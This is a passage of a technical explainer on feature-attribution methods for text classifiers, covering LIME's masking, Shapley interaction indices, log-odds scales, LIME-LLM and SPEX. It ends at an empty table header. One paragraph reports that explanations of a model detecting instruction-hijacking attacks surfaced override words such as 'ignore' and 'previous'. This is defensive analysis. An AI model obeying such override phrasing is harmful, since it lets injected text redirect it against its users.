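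The contrast arises partly because R squared is a ratio. For two features and *p* = 0.9, the linear surrogate has the same mean squared error for both rules, 0.0081. The output of the AND varies about 16 times as much as that of the OR, so the same error is a small share of the AND's variance but most of the OR's. The low score for the OR may not matter to someone who only needs to predict the output under light masking, since the output is almost always 1, but it should matter to someone who wants to know what the prediction depends on. In the birthday party example, cake and candles each had a weight of 0.5 under both rules. With 90 per cent of features visible, they get 0.9 each under the AND and 0.1 each under the OR. The OR's small weights correctly indicate that hiding one object has little effect, but they don't show that hiding both would reverse the prediction.

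A change of neighbourhood can reverse the sign of a weight. In the "not bad" example, the weight of "bad" is a weighted average of its effect without "not" (−2) and its effect with "not" (+1.5), which equals −2 + 3.5*p*. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the weight rises from −0.25 to +1.15 and R squared rises from 0.35 to 0.88. Both weights are correct for their own masks. As *p* approaches 1, the weights approach the effects of hiding one word at a time from the full phrase, and the weight of "bad" is positive there because hiding "bad" from "not bad" lowers the score.

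### The masks LIME draws

In LIME's default code, the closeness weight of a mask that hides a share *t* of the features is

$$\pi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-t}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where *ν*, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls. The default is 0.25 for both text and images, but the two versions draw their masks differently and so end up with different neighbourhoods.

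For images, LIME hides each superpixel with probability one half. Garreau and Mardaoui give about 100 superpixels as typical, and with that many, 96 per cent of masks hide between 40 and 60 of them. Within that range, the closeness weights fall only from 0.67 to 0.34. Overall, the weights raise the average share of visible superpixels from 50 to about 51 per cent. Image LIME is therefore hardly local, and its neighbourhood is close to the uniform masks of the earlier algebra, so the column for *p* = 0.5 is a good guide to its behaviour.

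Reducing the bandwidth doesn't solve this. The chance that a random mask hides ten or fewer of 100 superpixels is about 1 in 10¹⁷, so a sample of 1,000 will contain no such mask to give weight to. Gaudel and colleagues attribute LIME's failures at small bandwidths to drawing masks and weighting them in separate steps. Their alternative, S-LIME, draws examples near the input by fading each superpixel slightly towards black instead of removing it. They tuned each method's bandwidth to maximise its average R squared. On small colour photographs, S-LIME reached 0.84 for the AlexNet network and 0.69 for VGG16, compared with 0.55 and 0.50 for LIME. On handwritten digits, S-LIME scored higher than LIME for AlexNet (0.80 against 0.58) but slightly lower for VGG16 (0.56 against 0.57).

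These gains don't show that S-LIME would better predict the effect of hiding whole regions. Under small fades, a smooth network looks almost linear and S-LIME's weights approach the network's rate of change at the input, which differs from the effect of removing an object. The method also has no version for text, because a word is either present or absent.

Text LIME samples some lightly masked inputs, because it is equally likely to remove any number of distinct words, from one up to all of them. In a text of 35 distinct words, removing two is as likely as removing 17. Words are therefore not removed independently, since a sample that keeps one word has probably kept many others. Mardaoui and Garreau show that in a long text, *k* given words all survive with probability close to 1/(*k* + 1), whereas independent coin flips would give 1/2^*k*. For ten words, the probabilities are about 1 in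 11 and 1 in 1,024.

In a long text, this procedure is equivalent to choosing *p* at random between 0 and 1 for each mask and then keeping each word with that probability. The closeness weights count lighter masks more, which raises the average share of visible words to about 70 per cent. With the default bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give each word a weight of 0.63 in an AND of two words and 0.37 in an OR of two words. The weighted R squared is 0.81 for the AND and 0.59 for the OR. The independent-masking formula with *p* = 0.7 gives 0.82 and 0.46, so it is accurate for the AND but too low for the OR. It is too low because LIME's mixture still includes some heavily masked texts, where a single surviving word of an OR makes a difference to the output.

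### What the weights converge to

LIME samples its masks at random, so two runs give somewhat different weights. Both analyses prove that the weights converge to fixed values as the number of masks grows, but the guaranteed rate is far too slow to be useful. For images, the sufficient number of masks grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with a factor of e^(4/*ν*²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default bandwidth. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor when there are many superpixels or the bandwidth is small. Their experiments are better evidence that default sample sizes suffice, because ordinary runs of LIME on simple models gave weights close to the predicted limits.

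With equal closeness weights, a superpixel's weight converges to the difference between the average outputs with it visible and with it hidden. The limit for text is different because words tend to be visible at the same time. If a text contains words that raise the score, even a word with no influence has a higher average output when it is visible than when it is hidden. Mardaoui and Garreau find that, in a long text, a word's weight is proportional to the average output when it is visible minus the typical value of that average for the other words, and the subtraction removes the increase due to other words.

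The difference in sampling also affects how LIME divides credit for a joint effect. For an AND of *k* superpixels, each weight is about 1/2^(*k*−1), as in the digit experiment. Garreau and Mardaoui add that the credit is divided even if only a tiny part of the detected shape falls in a second superpixel. For an AND of *k* words in a long text, with equal closeness weights, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give about 6/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)). Both rules give 0.5 for a pair, but for ten features each word gets 0.045 and each superpixel 0.002. Text LIME is therefore less likely to lose a large group of jointly necessary features among small, unrelated effects.

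Some classifiers are linear in their inputs but not in the masks. For a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that a superpixel's weight is exactly the change in the sum when the replacement colour fills the region. The corresponding text classifier adds up TF-IDF scores, which measure how frequent a word is in the document and how rare it is elsewhere. The standard version rescales each document's scores to a fixed overall length, so deleting one word raises the scores of the rest. For documents with no dominant word, Mardaoui and Garreau derive weights of about 1.36 times each word's contribution to the original prediction. LIME's weights were close to these values in 100 runs with default settings on a document with 29 distinct words. The weights rank the words correctly, but reading them as contributions would overstate each one by about a third.

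In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the sign also reversed in practice, with the weight of the word "came" negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg had observed such sign reversals in an earlier analysis of LIME for tabular data, where some settings also cancelled a feature's weight altogether. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

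### Probabilities and log-odds

Many classifiers add up evidence and then convert the total into a probability. The total is often on the log-odds scale, where log-odds of *s* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The same change in log-odds changes a probability near one half more than a probability near 0 or 1.

Suppose the log-odds are 2*a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are 1 if the corresponding word is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The log-odds for the four masks are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so their second difference is zero and a linear surrogate fits perfectly. The probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, with a second difference of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. On this scale the words look redundant, because the first one leaves the probability little room to rise. A linear surrogate fitted to the probabilities under uniform masks has an R squared of 0.86.

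The apparent interaction also depends on the rest of the text. If the other words lower the log-odds by 4, the probabilities become 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, and the second difference is +0.28, so the same two words now look synergistic. If the other words lower the log-odds by 2, the second difference is zero on both scales. A pair term fitted to probabilities can therefore reflect the shape of the conversion from log-odds to probabilities more than how the classifier combines the two words.

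A change of scale cannot remove every interaction, however. In "not bad", revealing "bad" lowers the score when "not" is hidden and raises it when "not" is visible, on any scale that preserves the order of the outputs. Log-odds suit a reader who wants to know how the classifier combines evidence, but probabilities may be better for one who has to act on them. Log-odds also magnify tiny changes in probability near 0 and 1, so moving from 0.001 to 0.0001 is a larger step than moving from 0.5 to 0.88.

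### Both scales in an audit of text decision models

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared the probability and log-odds scales on language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. TypeSafe AI introduced this type of model with Jev in September 2026, and Delaunay used open models with the same design. Their probabilities are often close to 0 or 1, where the choice of scale matters most. In Delaunay's illustration, an emergency note contains two warning signs, and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

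The audit applied LIME to probabilities, and KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression for Shapley values, to both probabilities and log-odds. Switching scale required no further model runs because it only converts existing outputs. On 100 ordinary inputs to the smallest model, Delaunay measured the average fall in probability after deleting between 1 and 50 per cent of the words, starting with the top-ranked. The choice made little difference for a three-way judgement about whether one sentence follows from another, where the falls were 0.663 for LIME, 0.658 for KernelSHAP on probabilities and 0.664 for KernelSHAP on log-odds. On the yes-or-no version of the question, the log-odds explanation did worse, with a fall of 0.497 against 0.569 for LIME and 0.563 for KernelSHAP on probabilities.

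Delaunay compared KernelSHAP on log-odds with KernelSHAP on probabilities across four models. The log-odds version was significantly better when the measure was the fall in log-odds, but the two were indistinguishable when the measure was the fall in probability. An explanation fitted on one scale has an advantage in a test on that scale, so this is modest evidence for switching to log-odds.

A second experiment used rules with known logic. The instructions told the model to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Some rules required either of two words, some any one of three, and some both of two. Delaunay kept only the cases in which the model obeyed the rule, leaving 26 to 28 evaluations of each rule type across four models. The table gives the share of the code words that each method ranked at the top. Its last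 two columns give the share of cases in which pair scores identified the right pairs and the right sign, negative for an OR and positive for an AND. Pair scores average second differences over the states of a few other highly ranked words.

| Planted rule | Words found, LIME | Words found, KernelSHAP on probabilities | Words found, KernelSHAP on log-odds | Rule found from pairs, probabilities | Rule found from pairs, log-odds |
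|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 89% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 57% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 89% |
| Both of two words | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |

LIME loses on the OR rules, as the algebra predicts for masks that favour the full input. Under its default text masks, each word in an OR of three gets a weight of about 0.17, compared with a Shapley value of one third, so sampling noise can more easily push other words above it. KernelSHAP, also a first-order method, found every code word in the OR rules. It puts much of its weight on nearly empty masks, where one code word is enough to change the answer. Better masks were therefore enough to find the redundant words without interaction terms.

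Identifying the rule as well as the words takes pair scores, as it did with the cake and candles, and here the choice of scale affected the results. With three interchangeable words, the second difference for two of them is close to zero in probability whenever the third is visible, because the output is already near 1. In log-odds, another code word can still change the output noticeably. On the AND rules, log-odds did slightly worse, which Delaunay attributes to the logarithm magnifying small fluctuations near zero probability. The samples are small and the rules artificial, but the results agree with the arithmetic.

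Log-odds also helped explain how one of the audited models detected attempts to hijack a language model's instructions, where its probabilities were near 1. With log-odds, 23 per cent of the top-ranked words were known attack words, such as "ignore" and "previous", compared with 9 per cent for KernelSHAP on probabilities. Deleting one word at a time did better than either, at 33 per cent.

### Rewriting the text instead of adding terms

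All the masks so far leave gaps or placeholders. Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can produce "movie bad", which is unlike the sentences the classifier was trained on, so its output may be a poor guide to how it classifies ordinary text. An apparent interaction could then result from the broken sentence. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) addressed the same concern for images with LIME-G, which fills hidden superpixels with synthesised content and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged.

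*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write one sentence for each mask, keeping the visible words and replacing the hidden ones. An explanation uses 20 such sentences, compared with LIME's 5,000 masked texts. Half are meant to preserve the classifier's prediction and half to push it towards another class. For the latter, the model is told not to use synonyms for important hidden words. The surrogate is still linear, and the closeness weight averages two measures of similarity to the original, one based on shared words and one on meaning.

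Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with 50 sentences from each of three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), toxic posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They scored each method's word ranking against the words people had marked as the reason for the label. The score is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random ranking gives 0.5. The baselines included integrated gradients, which needs access to the classifier's internals; LLiMe, which has a language model paraphrase the whole sentence freely; and a version of SHAP.

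| Method | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the best score on every dataset, and Mihaila and colleagues report improvements over LIME of 34 to 135 per cent. The largest improvements may be misleading, because they come from the two datasets on which LIME did much worse than chance. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.664 on toxic posts and 0.745 on ungrammatical sentences, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. Weights that are so consistently reversed still carry information, and one possible cause is a mismatch over which class they refer to. The comparison with integrated gradients is more informative, and LIME-LLM leads it by 0.016 to 0.058.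 However, integrated gradients did better on film reviews and slightly better on toxic posts when measured by precision and recall, which rewards concentrating on the few marked words.

More seriously, the classifier's output no longer depends only on the mask. The same mask can produce one sentence that keeps the prediction and another that changes it, so a word's weight partly reflects what the language model wrote in its place. The language model has already learned which words tend to carry sentiment or offence, and the method deliberately hides words expected to matter. Both could raise agreement with human markings even if the classifier relied on something else. For the same classifier, scores on toxic posts ranged from 0.550 with GPT-4.1 to 0.659 with Gemini 3 Flash, depending on the language model used. The combined closeness weight made little difference. It was the best of three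 options only on toxic posts, although Mihaila and colleagues describe its benefit as consistent.

They conclude that the main obstacle to explaining text classifiers is the quality of the altered texts, not the simplicity of the surrogate. Their experiments don't test whether the surrogate is too simple, because none of the baselines has pair terms and the study doesn't measure how well any surrogate predicts the classifier's output on new texts. Fluent replacements might remove interactions caused by broken sentences, but the joint effect of "not" and "bad" would remain because it is part of the sentence's meaning.

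## How pair and triple scores are defined

A score for the joint effect of "not" and "bad" can be defined in more than one way. When those two words are the whole text, the second difference is the only candidate. In a longer text, the second difference usually depends on which other words are visible. Definitions that average it differently over those cases can disagree about the score's sign as well as its size. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced a program that computes up to ten such scores.

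Three features are enough to produce the disagreement. The earlier example of a question that requires three sentences is an AND of three features. The second difference for any two sentences is 1 if the third is visible and 0 if it is not, so any value from 0 to 1 is defensible as the pair's score.

### The Möbius transform

One answer is to measure each group with everything outside it hidden. Doing this for every group gives the Möbius transform:

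$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where *v*(*T*) is the output when only the features in *T* are visible. For a pair, *m* is the second difference with all other features hidden, and for a triple it is the third difference. Adding up *m*(*S*) over all groups whose members are visible gives the classifier's exact output on any mask. In other words, every value function is a weighted sum of AND rules, one for each group, and the Möbius coefficients are the weights. In the toy review with "never" and "fails", they are 1 for the empty group, −2 and −3 for the single words and 7 for the pair.

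The Möbius transform is exact only if one keeps all 2ⁿ terms. For the three sentences, the triple has a coefficient of 1 and every other group has 0, so an explanation that stops at pairs would contain only zeros, as if the model ignored the text. The coefficients also depend on nearly empty inputs. The pair coefficient for two words in a long review comes from four texts with at most two words each, which may reveal little about how the classifier treats the review.

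Large groups are also hard to measure, because calculating the coefficient of a seven-feature group involves adding and subtracting 128 outputs, and their errors accumulate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), using checkerboard functions that each had a single interaction of known size. They estimated each output by averaging over random replacements for the hidden features. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely but only detect a seven-way one. Small samples also produced spurious effects for smaller groups.

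### Why the Shapley axioms stop being enough

Four axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value. Linearity requires that when one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two. Symmetry gives equal scores to features that affect the output in the same way. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the output. Efficiency makes the scores add up to the output with all features visible minus the output with all features hidden.

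Sarpong and Commey point out that the uniqueness proof depends on a choice of building blocks, here the AND rules. Take an AND of three features in a longer text. The dummy axiom gives every other feature zero, symmetry gives the three members equal scores, and efficiency makes each of their scores 1/3. The same argument works for an AND of any size, and linearity extends the result to all value functions, since each is a weighted sum of AND rules. The Shapley value therefore divides every Möbius coefficient equally among the members of its group. Enouen and Liu (2025) recommend this definition in *INSTASHAP* as more intuitive than the usual average over orderings.

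When an explanation also scores pairs, the axioms, extended to groups of features, no longer determine the scores. For the AND of three features, symmetry gives each feature the same score *x* and each pair the same score *y*, and efficiency requires 3*x* + 3*y* = 1. This equation has many solutions. Each feature could get 1/3 and each pair 0, or each feature 0 and each pair 1/3, or each feature −1/6 and each pair 1/2. Linearity only carries the chosen solution over to other functions. A definition must therefore add a further condition, and some definitions also give up efficiency. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues describe the right extension of the Shapley value to groups as an open question.

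### Four definitions

The **Shapley interaction index**, from Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens, averages a group's difference over the states of the other features. Write Δ_S *v*(*T*) for the difference of group *S* when the features in *T* are also visible, *n* for the number of features, and *s* and *t* for the sizes of *S* and *T*. Then

$$I_{\text{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{t!\,(n-s-t)!}{(n-s+1)!}\; \Delta_S v(T)$$

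where *N* is the set of all features. For a single feature, this is the Shapley value. The index gives up efficiency in exchange for a recursive rule: a pair's score equals the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always visible, minus its Shapley value when the other is always hidden. With the third sentence always visible, the example becomes an AND of two and the first sentence has a Shapley value of 1/2. With the third always hidden, the value is 0. The pair's score is therefore 1/2.

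The **Shapley-Taylor index**, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed, keeps efficiency. Its formula depends on *k*, the size of the largest groups in the explanation:

$$I_{\text{ST}}(S) = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } s < k \\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{t}} & \text{if } s = k \end{cases}$$

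The added condition is that an AND rule contributes nothing to proper subsets of its features with fewer than *k* members, where *k* is the largest group size the explanation scores. If the explanation stops at pairs, an AND of three features gives nothing to single features and 1/3 to each pair. One can also compute the pair score by revealing the features in random order and taking the second difference just before the first member of the pair appears. In the example, this difference is 1 only if the sentence outside the pair comes first, which happens in a third of the orders.

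Tsai and colleagues defined the two remaining scores by least squares. Both are the coefficients of the surrogate of order *k* that best predicts *v*, but under different mask weights. **Faith-Shap** uses the weights that produce the Shapley value when *k* is 1. A mask with *t* visible features gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{t}\, t\,(n-t)}$$

and the surrogate must match *v* exactly when everything is visible and when nothing is. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only least-squares score that satisfies all four extended axioms. In terms of Möbius coefficients, it is

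$$I_{\text{FS}}(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{k-s} \sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ |T| > k}} \frac{(k+s-1)!\,(|T|-1)!\,(|T|-s-1)!}{(s-1)!\,(k-s)!\,(|T|-k-1)!\,(|T|+k-1)!}\; m(T)$$

**Faith-Banzhaf** weights all masks equally:

$$I_{\text{FB}}(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{k-s} \sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ |T| > k}} \left(\tfrac12\right)^{|T|-s} \binom{|T|-s-1}{k-s}\; m(T)$$

Both formulas start from the Möbius coefficient and add a share of every interaction too large to have its own term. Faith-Banzhaf replaces efficiency with a rule about merging features. Joining the first two sentences into one feature turns the example into an AND of two features, with a pair score of 1. This is the sum of the two sentences' separate scores with the third, which were 1/2 each.

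The four pair scores are easier to compare when written as averages over random masks. Each feature outside the pair stays visible with probability *p*, which is itself drawn at random. In explanations that go no higher than pairs, the scores differ only in the distribution of *p*. This follows from integral formulas that Tsai and colleagues collect and extend.

| Pair score | How it draws *p* | Average *p* |
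|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | all values equally likely | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | density 2(1 − *p*), which favours hiding | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | density 6*p*(1 − *p*), which favours the middle | 1/2 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | always 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the three-sentence example, the second difference is 1 exactly when the third sentence is visible, so each pair's score is the average *p*. Triples work the same way. When an AND of four features is explained up to triples, each triple scores 1/4 under Shapley-Taylor and 1/2 under the other three definitions.

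### The scores as predictions

Adding up the scores of all visible features and pairs turns a set of scores into a surrogate. The table shows the R squared of each surrogate for the AND of three features under uniform masks. The best linear fit also includes a constant of −1/4, and Faith-Banzhaf includes a constant of 1/8. The others have no constant.

| Explanation | Each feature | Each pair | Prediction with all visible (correct: 1) | R squared |
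|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear fit | 1/4 | none | 1/2 | 0.43 |
| Möbius, cut at pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | −6.62 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 0.86 |

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are efficient, so their scores add up to the full output. Faith-Banzhaf's scores miss the full output by 1/8, and its error on every other mask is the same size. Its mean squared error is 1/64, the lowest any pairwise surrogate can reach when all masks are weighted equally. Faith-Shap has a higher mean squared error, 1/48, because it must match the output exactly on the full and empty inputs.

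If each single feature has a score of *x*, efficiency fixes each pair's score at 1/3 − *x*. The surrogate then outputs *x* when one sentence is visible and *x* + 1/3 when two are, but both outputs should be 0. With three features, Faith-Shap weights these masks equally, so it sets *x* to −1/6, which makes the two errors equal in size. Shapley-Taylor sets *x* to 0, so the error occurs only on masks with two visible sentences.

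The Shapley interaction scores do badly because they count the same effect several times. In the example, the single-feature scores already add up to 1, and the pair scores add another 3/2. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that for an AND of *n* features the pair scores alone add up to *n*/2, even though the output never exceeds 1. The usual remedy is to subtract half of each pair score from each of its two features, which gives the pairwise case of Bordt and von Luxburg's *n*-Shapley values. In the example, this produces single-feature scores of −1/6 and pair scores of 1/2, the same as Faith-Shap. The two methods differ for an AND of four features, where each pair gets 1/3 with *n*-Shapley values and 3/10 with Faith-Shap.

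The corrected scores are also related to least squares. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) prove in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that, with four or more features, the pairwise Shapley interaction scores solve a regression on the errors left by the linear Shapley fit. However, this regression cannot revise the linear part, and it puts overwhelming weight on masks with at most one feature visible or at most one hidden. Of the four definitions, only the two "Faith" scores come from fitting all the coefficients together to predict the output.

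### When adding pairs makes predictions worse

The best-fitting surrogate with pair terms never predicts worse than the best linear one, but a surrogate built from pair scores that aren't fitted coefficients can. One example is the majority rule, which outputs 1 when at least two of three features are visible. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3, for an R squared of 0.33, while the best linear fit reaches 0.75.

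Dhamdhere and colleagues use the same majority-vote rule to argue for Shapley-Taylor. They find it reasonable to treat a majority vote as pure interaction, and object that the Shapley interaction score of each pair is zero. Their point has some merit as a description of how the rule works, because Faith-Shap gives each feature 1/3 and each pair 0, the same explanation it would give for a classifier that adds 1/3 for every visible feature. A reader would not learn that the features interact. But Faith-Shap predicts the outputs better, with an R squared of 0.67, so the better choice depends on whether the goal is to detect an interaction or predict outputs.

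Tsai and colleagues give a more extreme example. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1 unit, and every pair present costs 0.1 units through poor cooperation. One would expect single scores near 1 and pair scores near −0.1. Treating people as features and their presence as visibility gives the following results under uniform masks:

| Explanation | Each person | Each pair | R squared |
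|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.50 | none | −1.5 |
| Best linear fit | 0.51 | none | 0.94 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.10 | −9.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.97 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.11 | 0.99 |

A person working alone produces nothing, so Shapley-Taylor gives each person a score of 0. The pair scores must then add up to the full group's output, so they are positive even though each pair carries a penalty. Adding the pairs doubles the error of plain Shapley values for every group of two to ten people. The Shapley interaction score of each pair is 0 here. The linear Shapley fit is 0.5 too high for one person and 0.5 too low for ten. The pair correction is the same in both cases, so no value improves both.

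Tsai and colleagues chose this example to favour their own scores, and a real classifier's output may not jump so sharply between one visible feature and two. Still, the example gives a reason to expect low R squared from scores that treat nearly empty inputs specially, and Shapley-based scores do fit text models poorly.

The definitions disagree only when the classifier has interactions among more features than the explanation covers. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if no interaction involves more than *k* features, then *n*-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order *k* all equal the Möbius coefficients. The formula for Faith-Banzhaf gives the same result, because its correction includes only groups of more than *k* features. If accurately computed Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores of order *k* differ, the classifier must have interactions above that order. Such interactions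 may also exist when the scores agree, because their effects can cancel. Enouen and Liu describe Faith-Shap as blurring the larger interactions into the scores of smaller groups.

### Single-feature scores change meaning

In the three-sentence example, revealing a sentence never lowers the output, yet Faith-Shap gives each sentence a score of −1/6 and Faith-Banzhaf gives it −1/4. Someone who read these scores as LIME weights would wrongly conclude that each sentence counts against the answer. A weight in a linear surrogate is the predicted effect of revealing a feature, whichever other features are visible. When the surrogate also has pair terms, the single-feature score is the predicted effect of revealing the feature when all others are hidden. Each other visible feature changes that effect by the score for the pair.

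A feature's average effect equals its own score plus half the sum of its pair scores. Each sentence belongs to two pairs, and each pair has a score of 1/2, so Faith-Banzhaf gives −1/4 + 1/2 = 1/4, the weight in the best linear fit. Faith-Shap gives −1/6 + 1/2 = 1/3, the Shapley value. The same sum also gives the Shapley value for Shapley-Taylor and *n*-Shapley values. It does not apply to uncorrected Shapley interaction scores, because their single-feature scores are already Shapley values.

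The scores also depend on the largest group size allowed. With the same value function, raising this limit from one to two to three changes each sentence's Faith-Shap score from 1/3 to −1/6 to 0. Raising it from two to three lowers each pair's score from 1/2 to 0. Fumagalli and colleagues count this dependence as a disadvantage of Faith-Shap, since Shapley interaction scores do not change with the limit. Tsai and colleagues regard it as necessary, because the scores of all the groups in the explanation must add up to a fixed total.

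Researchers also disagree about whether a single-feature score should describe the feature in isolation. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a model that adds 1 for each of three features and a further *c* when all three are visible. They expect each feature to score 1, as it does under Shapley-Taylor. Corrected Shapley interaction scores and Faith-Shap both give 1 − *c*/6, which is negative when *c* is above 6. Objecting to this lower score is reasonable if the aim is to read off the model's formula. However, the lower score compensates for pair scores of *c*/2 each, which are too high when only two features are visible. Shapley-Taylor keeps the single scores at 1 but overestimates the output for two visible features by *c*/3, twice as much as Faith-Shap does.

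Single and pair scores need to be read together, as examples from film reviews show. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a BERT model that classified reviews from their first two sentences. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored +0.818. In another review, "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but the pair scored −0.375. For a different film-review classifier, Shapley-Taylor attributed 0.48 of the total change in output to the pair "A" and "crisp" in a review that began "A crisp psychological drama", although "A" had almost no effect alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues interpret this as extra emphasis on "crisp" because it comes at the start of the review.

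### What the "impossible trinity" rules out

No explanation method can always be readable, efficient and consistent. This theorem, which Zhang and colleagues call the "impossible trinity", applies to all these definitions. It starts with a set of functions that count as readable, such as all linear surrogates, and a larger set of functions that might need explaining. For any method, the larger set contains a function for which the method either changes its formula from mask to mask, and so is not consistent, or fails to match the output on at least one mask, and so is not efficient there.

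Given a function that is not readable, a consistent method returns one readable function for all its masks. If the method were also efficient on every mask, the returned function would match the original everywhere, so the original would be readable, which is a contradiction.

Under the theorem, an explanation can still be exact at the input being explained. Faith-Shap uses one formula for all masks and matches the original prediction, but in general it cannot also match the model's outputs for masks that keep only some of the features.

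Extra terms are still useful despite the theorem, because counting pair terms as readable enlarges the set of functions for which all three properties hold together. The AND and the exclusive-or of two features then have readable explanations that are exact on every mask, and allowing triple terms adds the AND of three features. The theorem still applies as long as some function has no readable explanation. Making every function readable would mean accepting explanations with up to 2ⁿ terms.

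A method can also give up consistency by using more than one formula. For the AND of three, it could use "0" whenever the third sentence is hidden and *z*₁*z*₂ whenever it is visible. Both formulas are readable and together they are exact, but the reader has to know which one applies. Zhang and colleagues show that separate formulas can reduce the total error by at most their total distance from their average, compared with using that average everywhere. For a single consistent formula, they use Harmonica, an existing algorithm that estimates the same surrogate as Faith-Banzhaf, but in the parity coding and with a Lasso penalty.

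The theorem does not indicate how large the remaining error is. It applies both to the AND of three inputs, where the best pairwise surrogate has an R squared of 0.86, and to the AND of ten, where the R squared is 0.05.

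## How well each order predicts text models

Only measurements on real texts can show whether a text model behaves like the AND of three features, where pair terms leave little error, or like the AND of ten, where they barely help. The SPEX paper has the fullest set of these measurements. Kang and colleagues fitted explanations of several orders to the same models and compared their R squared on random masks.

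### Texts, models and masks

The main test used 160 film reviews in eight groups of 20 by length, from 8–15 words to 1,024–2,047 words. Most came from IMDb. The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model trained to separate positive from negative reviews. Each word was a feature, and hiding a word meant replacing it with the token for unknown words. The value function was the raw score for "positive".

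Two further datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, contain questions about a text. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, while DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a passage. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, answered about 100 questions from each dataset. The value function measured how probable the model's original answer was when parts of the text were hidden.

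The number of masks used for fitting rose with the length of the text, from about 16,000 for the shortest to 43,000 for the longest, so LIME had several times its default of 5,000. Each of the 10,000 random test masks per input hid about half the features.

Faith-Banzhaf, the least-squares fit under uniform masks, gave the best results for pairs and triples. The test masks were also uniform, so each order's R squared estimates the share of variance that comes from groups up to that size.

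### How SPEX finds its terms

A 1,000-word review has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. SPEX avoids listing them all by searching for the few largest Fourier coefficients, whatever the size of their word groups. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail unless most coefficients are close to zero.

SPEX queries the model on blocks of 256 masks. It chooses the masks so that a standard transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, each containing the coefficients of many groups. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.

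SPEX identifies the group behind a large coefficient by repeating the block with some words switched from hidden to visible or from visible to hidden. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of switched words. For example, if the pair "never" and "fails" dominates one of the sums, switching only "never" flips the sign of that sum. The sign stays the same if SPEX switches only "acting", or both "never" and "fails".

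Switching one word at a time would take as many repeats as there are words. SPEX needs far fewer because it takes its patterns of switches from an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering damaged digital messages. The group corresponds to the message, and the small coefficients in the same sum correspond to noise. For the longest reviews, 56 versions of each block are enough. SPEX uses three independent sets of blocks, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 queries. Whenever SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other sums that contain it, which may reveal another, and searches again. The experiment's settings limited groups to roughly five features.

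For "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX reported the double negative "never fails" as a separate term.

### Film reviews

The table gives the average R squared for selected lengths. A dash marks a fit that Kang and colleagues did not run. The last column gives the average number of terms in the SPEX surrogate.

| Text | Length | LIME | With pairs | With triples | SPEX | SPEX terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
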